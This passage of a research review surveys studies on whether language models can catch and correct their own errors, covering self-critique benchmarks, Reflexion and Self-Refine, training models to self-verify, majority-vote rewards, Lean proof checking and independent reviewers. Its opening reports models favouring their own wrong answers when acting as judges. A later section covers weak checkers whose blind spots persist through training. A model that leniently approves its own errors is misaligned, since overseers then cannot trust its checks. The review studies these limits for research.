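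*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well models catch their own errors on medical questions about images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including its own, without being told which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in reasoning about sound recordings. Some of the best critics overall were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, and only two models were better at judging their own.

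Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared errors inserted by researchers with errors models made themselves. They put mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the written reasoning of models that think before answering. On GSM8K problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 often carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer, in 55% to 78% of cases.

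The models rarely recovered from their own errors. On the unaltered problems, the largest version reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning 5.5% of the time and corrected it in the final answer 0.5% of the time, or about once in eleven errors. The comparison with inserted errors isn't entirely fair, because models make their own errors mostly on problems they find hard, while the inserted errors also appeared in easy ones. The result still matters because a model working without outside help has to catch its own errors.

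Adding more copies of the same critic doesn't solve this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, note that more samples from a model reduce random error but can leave a shared, systematic error unchanged. Voting may also be a better use of the extra answers than debate. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, the copies got 83.0% right. A simple vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

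Circularity can also distort measurements of improvement. In *VeriPhy* (2026), a critic checks AI-generated video for physical impossibilities and rewrites the prompt to remove them. If the same critic then scores the new video higher, the video may be better, or it may only have met that critic's criteria. The researchers therefore added a separate rater that shared no components with the critic.

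### What outside help adds

The simplest way to measure the value of outside help is to test one correction method with and without it. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* using Reflexion, in which a model writes comments on its failed attempt before trying again. The figures are average percentages correct across several models. HotpotQA questions require combining facts, and the other three tests are in maths.

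| Method | HotpotQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80.8 | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| Reflexion without tools | 69.5 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Reflexion with tools | 88.0 | 89.9 | 68.2 | 81.4 |
| Self-Refine, without tools | 85.5 | 91.7 | 69.5 | 81.8 |

Reflexion worsens results on all four tests without tools and improves them on all four with tools. But Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without tools, does about as well as Reflexion with tools. The Self-Refine result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues.

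Weak first answers may again be part of the explanation. On GSM8K, asking the models to reason step by step scored 92.0%, slightly better than Self-Refine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%. Those questions normally have four options, so 18.6% is worse than guessing, and some of the gain may come from fixing formatting problems. Weak first answers can't explain everything, because step-by-step reasoning did not help on AQUA or MATH. Tools don't guarantee improvement either. CRITIC, another method that uses them, scored nine points below the first answers on GSM8K.

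In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had eight small models write hints for themselves. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer alongside its own reasoning and asked it to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then tried again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4% on average. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, often because the model repeated itself or strayed from the problem.

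Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake even when it has the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. They are probably right, but the test also requires some skill at teaching. A model might identify exactly what it did wrong and still write a poor hint, much as children trained to plan errands were worse partners for younger planners than adults were.

Larger models may write better guidance. In *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a template before criticising its answer. The template sets out the type of problem, the key quantities and the rules a solution has to follow. GPT-4o-mini solved 38.8% of puzzles in the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Ordinary Self-Refine lowered this to 25.5%, and the template raised it to 87.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, fell from 84.7%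 to 52.0% with Self-Refine and barely improved with a template, to 85.7%.

When smaller models used templates from larger ones, Qwen-2.5-7B improved by an average of 155% and Llama-3.3-70B by 121%. These percentages are relative to the models' starting scores, so small changes can look large. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 200% improvement on a 2025 maths competition was an increase from two correct answers out of 30 to six.

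The larger model, as the more capable regulator, helps the smaller one by giving it a template that describes the problem, but the template does not respond to the smaller model's mistakes. This is closer to an adult saying "corners first" before a child starts a jigsaw than to an adult noticing which piece she has put in the wrong place.

### Models trained to check their own work

Training gives the best evidence that models can learn to check themselves. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train some models to solve maths problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then tested both groups on solving new problems:

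| Model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to check | Average length of solutions, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 against 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 against 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 against 1,152 |

Models trained only as checkers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce). They also became better at judging another model's work. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge rose from 46% to 62%, whereas training it to solve problems had hardly changed its accuracy. So self-checking can carry over to other tasks, unlike the trained self-talk that impulsive children seldom used beyond the lesson.

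But these models learned to check with outside help. During training, a program compared each judgement with the known answer to the problem and rewarded the model if it had judged correctly. After training, the model could work without the known answers. This is similar to the sequence Vygotsky described.

Methods that seem to avoid the same outside signal can still use it. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) trained models to generate questions about what would follow if a step in their reasoning were wrong. Parab calls the method "verifier-free", but part of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. The gains were also small. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 33.1% to 35.8%, and the two largest models gained about 0.2 points each. Parab claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points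 in the paper's summary, but the largest gain in its tables is 2.7 points.

Majority voting is a stronger challenge to the idea that training needs an outside signal. A model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one, without checking them against a known answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why this often doesn't reinforce the model's mistakes. Each training step combines updates from many questions, so if the majority is wrong in a different way on each question, the errors mostly cancel out.

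The mathematics is simplest when the mistakes in the rewards are random. If a share *e* of the rewards is wrong, and *e* is less than a half, then on average:

change to the model = (1 − 2*e*) × change it would get from correct rewards

Whether wrong rewards share a pattern matters more than how many there are. With 30% of rewards wrong, the change is only 40% as large but points in the same direction, which Wilson and colleagues confirmed on a small Qwen model. When they made the same number of rewards wrong using a rule based on answer length, the change no longer pointed in that direction.

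With majority voting, a model can improve in training without known answers or a better teacher, at least on maths problems where its mistakes are scattered. Voting compares answers without criticising them. Training with known answers still gave better results, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions.

### Independent is not the same as more capable

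Vygotsky's followers usually assume that the regulator knows more than the learner, but for language models it may matter more that the regulator makes different mistakes from the learner.

Proof checkers are the clearest case. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check each step. The checker can't discover a difficult proof, and it contains far less mathematics than the models whose work it checks, but it rejects any step that doesn't follow, however confidently the model states it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines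 of Lean. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

A proof checker provides an independent standard and can identify a step that fails, but it can't suggest a better one. People also have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement.

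With ordinary reviewers, independence is harder to separate from ability. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain may come from independence, or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was also independent of Opus but reviewed no better than Opus did. Because the errors were planted, the study did not test how well reviewers catch Opus's own mistakes, where an independent reviewer should help most.

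A weaker critic can still be useful if it has the right training or an easy enough job. Kamoi and colleagues list several systems in which a small model, trained as a critic, gave feedback to the much larger GPT-3. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes making the job easier by requiring a model that criticises an answer to supply evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that a checker with limited time can verify. A person who could not solve the problem may still be able to confirm that a counterexample works.

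A weak checker's mistakes matter more, though, when it is used to train the model. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a loop in which a checker that takes little compute decides which answers need correcting. When it accepts a wrong answer, that error is left out of the training that might have fixed it. As training removes the errors the checker detects, the ones it misses make up a growing share of those that remain.

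Value judgements have no equivalent of Lean, because no program can prove that a reply is kind or that a compromise is fair. For tasks with no exact answer, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces the exact check with a learned judge, but the judge's standards still need a source. In Constitutional AI, they came from principles that people had written.

People can supply such standards without being more capable than the model. *CoBG* (2026) trained a critic of board-game rulebooks on players' reviews, and the critic became better at finding and repairing faults. A player can tell that waiting twenty minutes for a turn is boring without being able to design a game. This works only as long as people can tell what is wrong with the result, which is harder with medical or political advice because the harm from bad advice may take years to appear.

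### Correct feedback that models can't use

Even perfect feedback helps only if the learner can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact number of words or a required word in a particular position. After each draft, the program listed every violation. For a word-count rule, for example, it gave the current count, the target, and how many words to add or cut. The models could revise up to eight times.

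| Model | Tasks completed, averaged over three kinds of rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

A model's size was a poor guide to how well it corrected itself, and the small Llama model beat a Qwen model four times as large. Better first drafts don't explain gaps of this kind. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B the same drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama brought 84.6% of them to the required length and Qwen only 15.8%. Another Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when told to add up to 20 words or cut up to 10. When models failed, they often went back to an earlier draft they had already been told was wrong.

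These models received correct guidance but couldn't act on it correctly, like the three-year-olds who couldn't follow spoken instructions for the pyramid. A tutor might then try a different kind of help, but the program could only send another report of the same kind. The two strongest models needed little beyond these reports. For them, at least on tasks this easy to check, getting reliable feedback is harder than using it.
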